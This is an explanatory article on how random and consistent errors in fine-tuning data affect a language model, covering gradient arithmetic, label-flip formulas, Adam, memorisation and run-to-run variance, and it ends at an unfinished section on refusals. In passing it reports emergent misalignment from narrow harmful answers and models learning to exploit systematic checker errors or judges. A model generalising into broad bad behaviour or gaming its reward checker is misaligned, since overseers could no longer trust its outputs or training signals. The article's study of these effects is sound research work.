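# How small random noise in fine-tuning data changes a language model's behaviour, and when it does not

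## What noise in fine-tuning data is and how it reaches the model

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further, on a smaller dataset, to change how it behaves. Developers use it to turn a model that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions, and then to adjust the assistant's tone, its accuracy at mathematics or how readily it refuses dangerous requests. The data come from human annotators, other models and automatic pipelines, all of which make mistakes. Researchers call these mistakes noise.

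Whether a small amount of noise matters depends on the sort of noise and on what counts as mattering. One example will help to keep both in view. A company fine-tunes an assistant on 10,000 questions with their answers, and 100 of the answers, or 1%, are wrong. Does that change the assistant's behaviour? The size is realistic: Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the first fine-tuning stage of InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the standard recipe in 2022, at about 10,000 examples. (Newer recipes can use far more, about a million in the case of the open recipe Tülu 3.)

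### How one example changes the weights

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts.

Take an example from *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026): a passage about the Eiffel Tower, a question about the tower's date, and the answer "1889". Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that only three continuations are in play, and that the model gives "1889" a probability of 0.90, "1887" a probability of 0.08 and "the" a probability of 0.02. The training program first computes a loss, a number for how badly the prediction fits the target. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the target token, here −ln 0.90, or about 0.11.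 The program then computes the gradient, which gives for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew, and moves all the weights a small step the other way:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L$$

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and η for the learning rate, a small number such as 0.00001.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) explains that the gradient at the model's output equals the predicted probabilities minus the target, which is 1 for the token in the training example and 0 for all others. When the target is "1889", the gradient is −0.10, 0.08 and 0.02. The training step goes against the gradient, so it pushes the right answer up slightly. If the dataset instead contains the wrong answer "the 10th century", the first target token becomes "the", the loss rises to about 3.9, and the gradient becomes 0.90, 0.08 and −0.98.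 The push towards the wrong token is almost ten times as strong as the push towards the right one was. A wrong example pushes harder when the model is more confident in the right answer.

Training on one example also changes the model's predictions on other prompts. Ren breaks the effect of one update on a second example into three factors: the gap between prediction and target on the first example, the similarity of the two examples as measured by the model's gradients, and a correction for what the model already predicts on the second. In Ren's demonstration with handwritten digits, one training step on a picture of a "4" raised the probability of "4" for a picture of a similar-looking "9", but barely changed the prediction for a picture of a "0".

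Similar examples with correct labels can protect the model from a wrong label for a while. Ren trained a small network on artificial data with three classes and tracked its prediction for a mislabelled example. The prediction first moved towards the true class, because correctly labelled neighbours pulled it there. Once the network fitted those neighbours, the gap between its predictions and their labels shrank, which weakened their pull, and the prediction moved towards the wrong label. This network started from random weights, so the timing may not carry over to a large pretrained model. But the result suggests that the number of passes over the data matters as well as the number of errors in it.

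In practice, developers average the gradient over a batch of examples before each step, so even if a wrong answer produces a large gradient, it is averaged with the gradients from the rest of the batch. Lambert gives the batch size for fine-tuning OLMo 2, an open model, as 256 prompts. In the running example, a batch of that size has on average two or three wrong answers and more than 250 right ones, and one pass through the data takes about 40 steps.

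Many developers keep the original weights fixed and train a small set of added weights. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced the most popular method, *LoRA*. It adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to each large weight matrix W₀, so the model computes with W₀ + BA. Training adjusts only A and B, and B starts at zero so that the model starts out unchanged. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, LoRA cut the file stored for each fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

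Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction datasets when it was applied to all the layers of the model. LoRA did worse when the data exceeded the add-on's capacity and, on a set of 10,000 examples, when the batches were large. This is some evidence that results from LoRA experiments apply to full fine-tuning. However, the comparisons used ordinary data without added errors, so the add-on may still be too small to absorb errors as full fine-tuning would.

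### Three methods of fine-tuning

The procedure above is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The dataset consists of prompts and answers, and the model learns to reproduce the answers. Lambert notes that developers normally compute the loss on the answer alone, so the model learns to reproduce typos in the answers but not those in the prompts.

Preference training replaces the single right answer with a comparison. *WildTrace* (2026) describes an example as a question, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on these comparisons, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The older method first trains a separate reward model to predict which answers people like, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

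The third method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), needs no written answers to imitate. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and an automatic checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0, for instance by comparing the final result with a reference answer or by running a program against tests. As Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, explain, the common training algorithm GRPO then scores each attempt against the rest of its group:

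$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G) + \epsilon}$$

The score of attempt i is (rᵢ − mean(r)) / (std(r) + ε), where rᵢ is the attempt's reward, mean(r) and std(r) are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all G attempts, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive score more likely and attempts with a negative score less likely. If two of four attempts are right, the scores should be +1, +1, −1 and −1. But if one of the right attempts ends in "0.5" where the reference has "1/2", a checker that only compares characters will reject it. The scores then become about +1.7 for the remaining accepted attempt and −0.6 for the other three, so the training step discourages a correct solution as much as each wrong one.

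Researchers at Thinking Machines estimate that in supervised fine-tuning, every token of an example's answer gives the model information, whereas in reinforcement learning a reward gives it roughly one bit per attempt. A single wrong reward therefore misinforms the model much less than a page of wrong text. A wrong reference answer is worse than a single wrong reward because it can make the reward wrong for every attempt at that problem, and in one of their experiments the model made 32 attempts at each problem.

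The training stage at which an error enters may also matter. Lambert advises practitioners that models can recover from some noise in supervised fine-tuning if further stages follow. This is a rule of thumb based on experience, and Lambert gives no threshold for how much noise is recoverable.

### Kinds of noise and how to count them

| Kind of noise | Clean version | Corrupted version | Where it sits |
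|---|---|---|---|
| Typo in a prompt | "The food was terrible" | "The fodo was terrible" | Input |
| Wrong answer | Eiffel Tower: "1889" | Eiffel Tower: "the 10th century" | Label |
| Flipped preference | Polite reply preferred, rude reply rejected | Rude reply preferred, polite reply rejected | Label |
| Faulty reward | "0.5" earns 1 when the reference is "1/2" | "0.5" earns 0 | Label |
| Random tokens | "Translate this sentence" | "lamp seven Translate ing this sentence" | Input or label |
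| Noise in the internal representation | A word's numbers begin 0.31, −0.12 | They begin 0.33, −0.15 | Input |

Unlike the other kinds of noise, noise in the internal representation is always added deliberately. Before any other processing, a model converts each token into a long list of numbers, its embedding, and researchers sometimes add small random amounts to those numbers during training.

Input noise corrupts the prompt but leaves the answer intact. The gradient still pushes the model towards the right answer, and a model that learns to treat "the fodo was terrible" as a complaint has learned something useful. Label noise corrupts the target (an answer, a class label, a preference or a reference solution), so the gradient pushes the model towards something false. Input noise can also create a label error. For example, if a slip deletes the word "not" from a question, the old answer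 is now wrong.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes two sources of false targets in RLVR, wrong reference answers and checkers that misjudge whether an answer matches the reference. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives reasons to expect both: unit tests cover only a few cases, human and machine-made labels contain errors, and language model judges are unreliable and can be exploited. We need two rates to describe a checker's errors, one for wrong attempts that it accepts (false positives) and one for right attempts that it rejects (false negatives).

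For most other data, a single noise rate gives the share of training examples that contain an error, which is 1% in the running example. Equal noise rates can mean very different amounts of damage, because an error may affect only part of an example. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* added typos to about 10% of the words in each affected prompt, so at a noise rate of 40%, roughly 4% of all prompt words contained a typo. In the same experiments, a 40% rate of label noise meant that 40% of the examples had a completely wrong target.

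### Random errors and consistent errors

Two datasets can have the same noise rate and the same kind of noise but affect a model very differently in training. In one version of the running example, the 100 wrong answers come from tired annotators. One gives the wrong date for the Eiffel Tower, and another translates a warning about swimming at night as a French sentence about strawberry season. In another version, all 100 are answers to medical questions, and every one recommends too high a dose. The annotators' mistakes are random noise, because they are independent of one another and of the content. The dosage mistakes are consistent errors, which share a pattern and so all push the model in the same direction.

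The same kind of noise can be random or consistent. Typos can be random, but scanning software that reads every "rn" as "m" makes consistent ones. In preference data, an annotator's accidental clicks on the wrong reply are random errors, while a habit of always favouring the longer reply produces consistent ones. The checker that rejects "0.5" also makes a consistent error, since it rejects every decimal answer to a problem whose reference answer is a fraction.

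Gupta and Joshi make the same distinction for RLVR. They call a checker error random if its probability depends only on whether the attempt was correct, and systematic if it depends on another property of the attempt, such as its format or a keyword. A model can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, for instance by writing fractions, but not random ones. They conclude from 58 studies of checker errors that the structure of an error matters more than its rate.

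Many experiments use reviews labelled only positive or negative, and flipping some of these labels at random is a borderline case of random noise. The choice of reviews is random, but with only two labels, every error is the opposite of the truth. All the errors therefore contradict the same rule, whereas wrong dates scatter over many possible dates.

### Three meanings of a change in behaviour

To tell whether the 100 wrong answers changed the assistant, the company can compare it with a clean control, a model fine-tuned in the same way on the corrected data. The two models can differ in three senses, and whether they do depends on which sense is meant.

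In the weakest sense, a model's behaviour changes if some individual outputs differ, and noise in the fine-tuning data almost certainly causes this. The errors alter the gradients, so the final weights differ slightly. Where two tokens had nearly equal probabilities, this can change which one is more likely, and all the text after that token may then differ too. These differences are weak evidence of an effect specific to the noise, because repeating the training with another seed (the number that fixes random choices such as the order of the data) also produces them.

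In a stronger sense, a model's behaviour changes when its average scores change, but these can stay about the same even when many outputs differ. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a small and older language model, with five different seeds. On a test of yes-or-no questions, the five versions averaged 85% accuracy and varied by about half a percentage point or less, but two versions typically disagreed on about 5% of the questions.

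Scattered errors at a rate of 1% probably do not change the average score detectably. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, flipping 20% of the labels in 10,000 reviews lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. Assuming the damage shrinks in proportion to the noise rate, 1% would lower accuracy by less than 0.2 points. The test set had 1,000 reviews, and at 94% accuracy, the random selection of that many reviews already makes a score uncertain by about 0.75 points.

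The third sense concerns broad traits such as honesty or the refusal of harmful requests. *Value Drifts* (2025), for example, traces a model's values through the stages of its training. A measure of a trait is also an average, such as the share of dangerous requests that a model declines, but it covers prompts unlike those in the fine-tuning data. Accuracy on reviews can therefore stay level while refusals drop. Whether a trait changes depends on what the 100 wrong answers have in common. Unrelated wrong dates and mistranslations share almost nothing that a model could generalise from, except perhaps being wrong. Answers that all recommend overdoses are much more alike, and researchers have found that narrow sets of harmful answers can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. We can't tell from the noise rate alone whether 100 such answers among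 10,000 would be enough to cause it.

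## Theory: why random errors mostly cancel, and where the argument fails

Random errors usually do less damage than you would expect from their number, because their effects mostly cancel. A short calculation shows why they cancel and which assumptions this depends on. Real fine-tuning data often violates those assumptions.

### Flipped yes-or-no labels

Take a group of similar yes-or-no questions for which the true answer is "yes" with probability p. An annotator flips each label with probability e, whatever the question. A "yes" can then enter the dataset in two ways. Either the true answer is "yes" and the annotator leaves it alone, which has probability p(1 − e), or the true answer is "no" and the annotator flips it, which has probability (1 − p)e. The share of "yes" labels is the sum:

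$$q = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

A flexible model with plenty of data learns q instead of p because the average loss is lowest when the network's output for each input equals the average of the targets for that input (Bishop, 1995, *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*).

With p = 0.95 and e = 0.1, q is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.1 = 0.86. If the model always gives its most probable answer, its answer stays the same despite the flips. But chatbots often sample, meaning they pick each answer at random according to its probability. A sampling model answers "no" 14% of the time instead of 5%. If a reply contains ten such choices, the chance of taking the likelier option every time falls from 60% to 22%. At a noise rate of 1%, as in the running example, q is 0.941 and that chance falls only to 54%.

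The formula can also be written as q − 0.5 = (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5), so the flips multiply the model's distance from 0.5 by 1 − 2e. When e is below 0.5, this factor is positive and the more likely answer stays the more likely one. At e = 0.5 the factor is zero and the labels carry no information. Above 0.5 the factor is negative and the model favours the less likely answer. With e = 0.9, for example, a true probability of 0.95 becomes 0.14.

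*Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) gives a geometric version of this result for a simple classifier that relies on the difference between the average "yes" example and the average "no" example. Flipping labels symmetrically with probability e multiplies this difference by 1 − 2e. This shortens the arrow between the two averages without changing its direction, so the classifier makes the same decisions as before.

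All this requires equal flip rates in both directions. Suppose annotators turn 20% of the true "yes" labels into "no" but never make the reverse mistake. Then q = 0.8p, and the top answer wrongly becomes "no" whenever p lies between 0.5 and 0.625. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, give a formula for the damage. If the two flip rates are α and β, both below one half, the error rate can grow by a factor of

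$$1 + \frac{2|\alpha-\beta|}{1-2\max(\alpha,\beta)}$$

which is 5/3 here. Questions with p just under 0.625 reach this worst case, because the model's error on them rises from 37.5% to 62.5%.

### More than two possible answers

Random errors do less harm when there are more ways to be wrong. Priebe and colleagues extend the result to K possible answers, where a share α of the labels is wrong and every wrong answer is equally likely:

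$$q_k = \left(1-\alpha-\frac{\alpha}{K-1}\right)p_k + \frac{\alpha}{K-1}$$

The ranking of the answers stays the same as long as α, the share of wrong labels, is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of possible answers. For ten answers, that limit is 90%. If half the labels are wrong, the right answer still gets 50% of the labels and each wrong answer gets under 6%. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same noise as a mixture in which some labels come from the true distribution and the rest are drawn uniformly at random from all the answers. The random labels add an equal amount to every answer's share, so they can't change which answer is most common.

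Priebe and colleagues checked this on two standard ten-class image datasets. Their networks' accuracy fell very slowly until the noise rate approached 90%. When they instead moved every wrong label to the next class, so that a mislabelled 3 always became a 4, the limit dropped to 50%. The annotators' scattered wrong dates for the Eiffel Tower resemble the noise in the first experiment.

Pure gibberish competes with the right answers even less, because it follows prompts that don't occur in real text. *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (Ru, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found that replacing 5% of a small GPT-2 model's pre-training data with random tokens raised its loss on clean text by only 0.2%. The paper also proves that a small enough share of such noise leaves the best possible model unchanged. The proof assumes that no prompt occurs in both the clean text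 and the noise, which is false when the noise consists of wrong answers to real questions.

### Random and consistent pushes

We can also see the cancellation in the weights. Suppose that each of the 100 wrong answers pushes the weights by one unit in some direction vᵢ. The squared length of the total push is

$$\Big\|\sum_i v_i\Big\|^2 = \sum_i \|v_i\|^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} v_i \cdot v_j$$

The first sum is always 100. The second has 9,900 terms, one for each ordered pair of errors, and each term measures how closely the directions of two pushes match. In a space with millions of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, so these terms are close to zero and the total length is about √100 = 10. If all the pushes point the same way, every term is 1, the squared length is 10,000 and the total length is 100. The gap widens with more errors, because the total length grows with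 the square root of their number when the pushes are random and in proportion to their number when the pushes are consistent.

Even slight agreement between pushes makes their total much larger. If 100 pushes of one unit each have a pairwise cosine similarity of only 0.1 (where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction), the total is √(100 + 990), or about 33 units, compared with 10 if they were all perpendicular.

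The comparison of lengths understates the difference. Suppose moving the weights in one direction would make the model ruder. The 10 units of random movement are unrelated to that direction, so in a space of a million dimensions they typically move the weights about 10/√1,000,000 = 0.01 units along it, while a hundred consistent pushes towards rudeness move them 100 units.

Real errors, however, push the model by different amounts, and even unrelated wrong answers have an effect in common, because each lowers the probability of a right answer. That shared effect doesn't cancel, which is why 0.95 falls to 0.86 in the flipped-label calculation.

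### How adaptive optimisers complicate the sum

Adding up pushes in this way describes plain gradient descent, where a gradient twice as large moves a weight twice as far. Most developers train language models with Adam, an optimiser that sets the step for each weight separately. Balles and Hennig (2017), in *Dissecting Adam*, rewrite Adam's step for weight i, leaving out a tiny constant, as

$$\Delta\theta_i = -\eta \;\text{sign}(m_i)\,\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + s_i^2/m_i^2}}$$

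where η is the learning rate, mᵢ is a running average of the weight's recent gradients and sᵢ² is an estimate of their variance.

The formula dampens random errors but could amplify consistent ones. If a weight's gradients fluctuate by three times their average, the fraction is 0.32, so the weight moves by about a third of a full step. Disagreement between examples therefore slows the weight down. But a weight with a steady gradient of 0.001 moves as far as one with a steady gradient of 1, because the fraction depends only on how large the fluctuations are relative to the average. Suppose only one kind of error affects a weight, and only in 1% of the steps. The weight's average gradient is 1% of the gradient in those steps, but its typical step under Adam is about 10% of a full one. Rare, consistent errors can thus have more influence under Adam than their share of the data suggests, at least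 on weights that the rest of the data doesn't affect.

The helpful effect may also be weak in practice. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) compared Adam with two variants that treat the damping differently, and all three performed very similarly. It concluded that Adam mostly follows the sign of the averaged gradient and that the damping is secondary.

*On the Optimization and Generalization of Two-layer Transformers with Sign Gradient Descent* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence that Adam is sensitive to noise. Each example in its artificial data has a part that reveals the example's class and a part that is random. The paper proves that a small transformer trained using only the signs of the gradients fits this data quickly by memorising the random parts, so its loss on new examples stays high. In the experiments, Adam behaved in much the same way,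 and plain gradient descent did better on noisy images of handwritten digits at every noise level. The proof assumes that the random part is far stronger than the informative one and that the network starts from random weights. It is therefore a reason to expect weaker cancellation under Adam, but we can't use it to estimate how much weaker the cancellation is when 1% of the answers are wrong.

### When noise acts as a regulariser

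Under some conditions random noise is useful, because it acts as a regulariser, a pressure towards simpler solutions. Bishop showed this for noise in the inputs. Suppose that a network has one input x and one output y(x), and that we add a small random number ξ, with mean zero and variance s², to the input each time the network sees it. Expanding y(x + ξ) in powers of ξ and averaging the squared error over the noise gives

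$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big\langle (y(x+\xi)-t)^2 \big\rangle \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(y-t)^2 + \tfrac{s^2}{2}\Big[(y')^2 + (y-t)\,y''\Big]$$

where t is the target and y′ and y″ are the first and second derivatives of the output. The last term averages out near the optimum, because there y equals the average of t. This leaves a penalty of s²(y′)²/2 on steep functions. With s = 0.1, a slope of 1 costs 0.005 and a slope of 10 costs 0.5. For yes-or-no outputs trained with the logarithmic loss, the penalty is divided by y(1 − y), so it weighs more heavily where the network is confident.

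Bishop assumes a large dataset, a flexible network and noise that is small, independent between inputs and drawn afresh each time an example is presented. Small random numbers added to a model's embeddings come close to meeting these conditions. Typos don't, because a typo replaces one token with others whose embeddings may be quite different, and the same typo appears on every pass through the data.

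Noise in the labels can have a similar effect, though it works on the weights. A large network can fit its training data perfectly in many ways, and without noise, training stops at whichever perfect fit it reaches first, since the gradient there is zero. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, studied stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from randomly chosen examples, and added a new random amount to the label at every step. The weights then keep jittering and drift slowly along the set of perfect fits. They settle only where the following quantity is at a local minimum within that set:

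$$\text{reg}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|\nabla_\theta h(x_i,\theta)\big\|^2$$

Here h is the network's output, so the sum measures how sensitive the outputs on the n training examples are to small changes in the weights. When Blanc and colleagues fitted small networks to 12 points, training without noise gave irregular curves that depended on the starting weights, while training with label noise gave simple curves that barely depended on them.

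Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, turned this local result into a more general one. They prove that SGD with fresh label noise approaches a stationary point (a place where the gradient is zero) of

$$L(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{B}$$

where L is the training loss, η the learning rate, σ² the variance of the label noise and B the batch size. For small learning rates, R is about a quarter of the summed curvature of the loss over all weight directions. The penalty therefore favours flat solutions, where a small change in the weights barely raises the loss. The proof assumes a smooth network that starts close to a perfect fit.

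To test the theory, Damian and colleagues took two image classifiers that fitted their training data perfectly but scored only 76% and 48% on new images. They then continued training while randomly flipping each label with 20% probability, drawing new flips at each step. The first classifier reached the accuracy of ordinary SGD training, and the second came within 1% of it.

*Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (Li, Wen and Lyu, 2025) extends the theory to Adam. It proves that under label noise Adam reduces the sum of the square roots of each weight's curvature, whereas SGD reduces the sum of the curvatures themselves. For two weights, curvatures of 2 and 2 have the same sum as curvatures of 4 and 0, but their square roots add up to about 2.8 rather than 2. Adam therefore tends to find solutions that rely on few weights. In the paper's experiments, Adam recovered a rule with few active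 inputs from less data than SGD needed, but it had no advantage in a matrix problem where simplicity takes another form. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026) describes a different benefit of label noise. The noise makes the second layer of these networks oscillate, which moves the network from a regime in which its internal features barely change to one in which it learns new ones.

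Wrong answers in a fine-tuning set probably don't help in this way. Li, Wen and Lyu estimate that the drift towards flatter solutions takes on the order of 1/η² steps, where η is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.00001 that is ten billion steps, compared with about 40 for one pass through the 10,000 examples. The estimate leaves out constants that could change the figure a lot, but the gap is enormous. The theory also requires fresh noise at every step, whereas a wrong answer in a dataset is the same on every pass. Blanc and colleagues point out that a dataset with two contradictory copies of each example would work like fresh noise, so disagreement between annotators about the same question may fit the theory better than a single wrong answer does.

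### Clean patterns first, wrong labels later

A large network can memorise a wrong label if training repeats it on every pass through the data. The network can then give the wrong answer a probability near 1 for that exact prompt while answering similar prompts correctly, so the flipped-label formula no longer describes the result.

Networks usually memorise wrong labels late in training. In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) trained an image classifier after flipping 40% of the labels at random. At first it predicted the true class even for many of the mislabelled images, and it reproduced the wrong labels only later. The cause is the same as in Ren's experiment with a mislabelled example. The correctly labelled majority dominates the gradient until the network has fitted it, and then the wrong labels dominate. Liu and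 colleagues prove that this happens even in a linear classifier, provided the data have almost as many dimensions as there are examples.

Language models can also learn a general rule before they memorise the errors in their training data. *Reason to Rote* (2025) describes models trained on sums with some wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143 (the correct answer is 5485). By step 4,000 they answered nearly all the mislabelled sums correctly, although they had never seen the correct answers to those sums in training. They later memorised the wrong answers but still solved new sums almost perfectly, so memorising errors need not stop a model from applying the rule elsewhere. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites an earlier study of BERT, a small language model, which found three phases in fine-tuning on noisy labels: fitting, settling and memorisation.

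Networks usually learn the right labels before they memorise the wrong ones, but there is at least one clear exception. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113, where the sum starts again from zero after 112. The networks memorised the wrong labels slightly faster than they learned the right ones, and the gap was larger when errors were rarer. The order was similar with handwritten digits. Liu and Lu computed every training step from the whole dataset, and they suggest that in this setting a wrong label can produce a larger gradient than a right one. Modular addition may also be a special case because knowing neighbouring sums helps little before the network has found the rule. A pretrained model already has features that link similar questions, so I expect fine-tuning to follow the usual order more closely,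 but nobody has proved that it must.

The same experiments show that a network can learn a rule even when memorised errors mask it. With 80% of the labels wrong, the networks answered poorly. But when Liu and Lu kept only the strongest repeating pattern in each neuron's weights, accuracy on new sums was nearly perfect.

To keep a model from memorising errors, a developer may have to stop fine-tuning very early. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned models with 1.4 to 70 billion weights and tracked how much training text they could repeat word for word. Memorisation rose sharply in the first few passes through the data, often before the models reached their best scores. A model stopped at its best score may therefore have already memorised some of the errors.

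A model's top answers, and so its accuracy, can also stay the same while the probabilities it assigns get worse, as in the flipped-label calculation. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that with too much training, accuracy on test questions stayed stable while perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the test text, rose quickly. The models also became less robust, and their confidence became less reliable.

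Limiting how much the model can store should slow memorisation. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites a 2024 study in which LoRA and similar methods generally held up better than full fine-tuning at label noise levels of 20–60%. The study's explanation is that these methods train few weights, which leaves less room to memorise individual errors.

### Few examples and errors that depend on content

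The guarantee of Priebe and colleagues holds only as the amount of data grows without limit. In practice, the result depends on how many examples bear on the same question. Suppose each label has a 10% chance of being wrong and the model gives the majority answer for each question. The majority is wrong 0.9% of the time with five labels, 2.8% with three, and 10% with one. If the Eiffel Tower's date appears only once in the dataset and that answer is wrong, no other label can correct it. Pretraining helps here, because the right date probably appeared many times in the pretraining data.

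Errors that depend on content are a more serious problem, and more data doesn't solve it. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) gives a guarantee for comparing any two models on noisy labels, and proves that it holds for all datasets only if each example has the same chance of error and all wrong classes are equally likely.

The flipped-label formula shows how this can happen at a low noise rate. The e in the formula is the noise rate among similar questions, which can be far higher than the rate for the whole dataset. Suppose the 10,000 examples include 150 questions about whether a dose is safe, and all 100 errors fall among them. The overall noise rate is 1%, but the rate for these questions is 67%, well above the 50% limit. A model that fits the data will answer most dose questions wrongly. On a test with the same mix of topics as the dataset, the model's overall score can fall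 by at most 1.5 points, because only 1.5% of the questions are about doses.

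## How much models differ when training is merely repeated

Two models fine-tuned on the same clean data rarely get the same score. If the company's assistant scores 1.5 points lower than the clean control after fine-tuning on the 100 wrong answers, the errors may be the cause, but the company can conclude this only if the drop is larger than the usual gap between clean controls. That usual gap is the run-to-run variance, and the company can measure it only by training several times.

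Even two runs with the same seed can differ, because graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding.

### One weight, changed in its last digit

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, looked for the smallest change that affects a finished network. They trained an image classifier twice, with everything identical except one weight in the first layer, which they changed to the next number the computer can represent, such as from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After three passes through the data, one network had an accuracy of 41% and the other 31%. By the end of training, both had reached about 90%, but the two networks still differed.

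Across 100 such runs, each with a different weight changed, pairs of networks disagreed on an average of 10.6% of the test images. The figure was 10.7% when Summers and Dinneen varied the starting weights, data order, random image alterations and rounding all at once. The standard deviation of the accuracy was 0.21 percentage points with a single weight changed and 0.26 with everything varied. A small language model gave similar results, but in a network without hidden layers, changing one weight altered none of the predictions.

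So the sources of randomness do not simply add up. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found the same with a language model of 300 million weights. The standard deviation of its final loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. Independent effects would have combined to about 0.0105. (With five models per condition, these figures are rough.)

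A wrong label in the training data changes the weights by far more than one digit in the tenth decimal place. In a network this unstable, a single wrong label would probably change a tenth of the predictions, but so would shuffling the clean data.

### Early training and pretrained models

These networks all started from random weights, whereas fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, developed a procedure that works for both:

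1. Train a network up to a chosen step.
2. Copy it, and add a small change of known size to the copy's weights.
3. Train the original and the copy to the end on the same batches in the same order, with no other randomness.
4. Measure how far apart they are.

Their main measure is the loss barrier. If θ and θ′ are the two sets of final weights and ℓ is the training loss, the barrier is

$$\sup_{\alpha \in (0,1)} \Big[\ell\big(\alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta'\big) - \alpha\,\ell(\theta) - (1-\alpha)\,\ell(\theta')\Big]$$

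The formula gives the barrier, which is the most that the loss rises above the level expected from the two ends along a straight line between the networks. If both networks have a loss of 0.1 and the network halfway between them has a loss of 1.5, the barrier is at least 1.4, and a ridge of high loss separates the two solutions. If the barrier is zero, both networks lie in the same valley, and averaging their weights gives a network that works.

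Kwok and colleagues found that changing one weight in an image classifier at the start of training reliably produced a large barrier. Small changes made only 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect. By the halfway point, a change had to be about a tenth the size of the initial weights to produce a barrier.

This seems to conflict with a result from Summers and Dinneen, who kept training identical for the first 50 of 500 passes and still got almost the full spread in accuracy. But Kwok and colleagues made one change and then removed all randomness, while Summers and Dinneen let the randomness continue to the end. Two networks in the same valley can also answer individual questions differently. Errors in fine-tuning data resemble the continuing randomness in Summers and Dinneen's experiment, because new ones appear throughout the run.

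Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than networks with random weights. Image models also became more stable with more pretraining, but language models did not always. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT taken after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining, and the version with the most pretraining had the largest barriers on two of the tasks. OLMo, a larger language model, could also become less stable with more pretraining when fine-tuned on mathematics problems. Kwok and colleagues suspect that a model can fit its pretraining text so closely that it becomes brittle. We can't assume that a language model with more pretraining will be more stable when its fine-tuning data contains errors.

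### Luck on the test and real differences in quality

Some of the variation in test scores between runs comes from which questions happen to be in the test. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023) reports training the same image classifier 60,000 times, with a difference of 1.4 points between the best and worst runs. Jordan then split the test images into two halves. The quarter of the runs that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points. Jordan estimated that the variance in true accuracy was about a twentieth of the variance in test scores.

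Fine-tuned language models can differ more than that. Jordan found little real variation among copies of BERT-base but a good deal among copies of BERT-large. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) also reported sizeable differences between BERT models that differed only in their seeds, especially on small datasets. With RoBERTa-large, Zhou and colleagues averaged 69.6% on one small dataset, with a standard deviation of 18 points across five seeds. Those figures are consistent with three runs at about 84% and two at about 47%, which would suggest that the two lower runs learned nothing.

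Much larger models also have occasional bad runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 36 billion weights to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in the seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had already drawn conclusions from smaller score differences, and the repeated runs overturned five of those conclusions. In the low-scoring run, the model omitted the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% in the other runs, so part of the drop came from formatting.

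Other measures barely changed across the same three runs. The model always reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of its reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. The company would therefore need to estimate run-to-run variance separately for each behaviour it cares about.

### Refusals after clean fine-tuning

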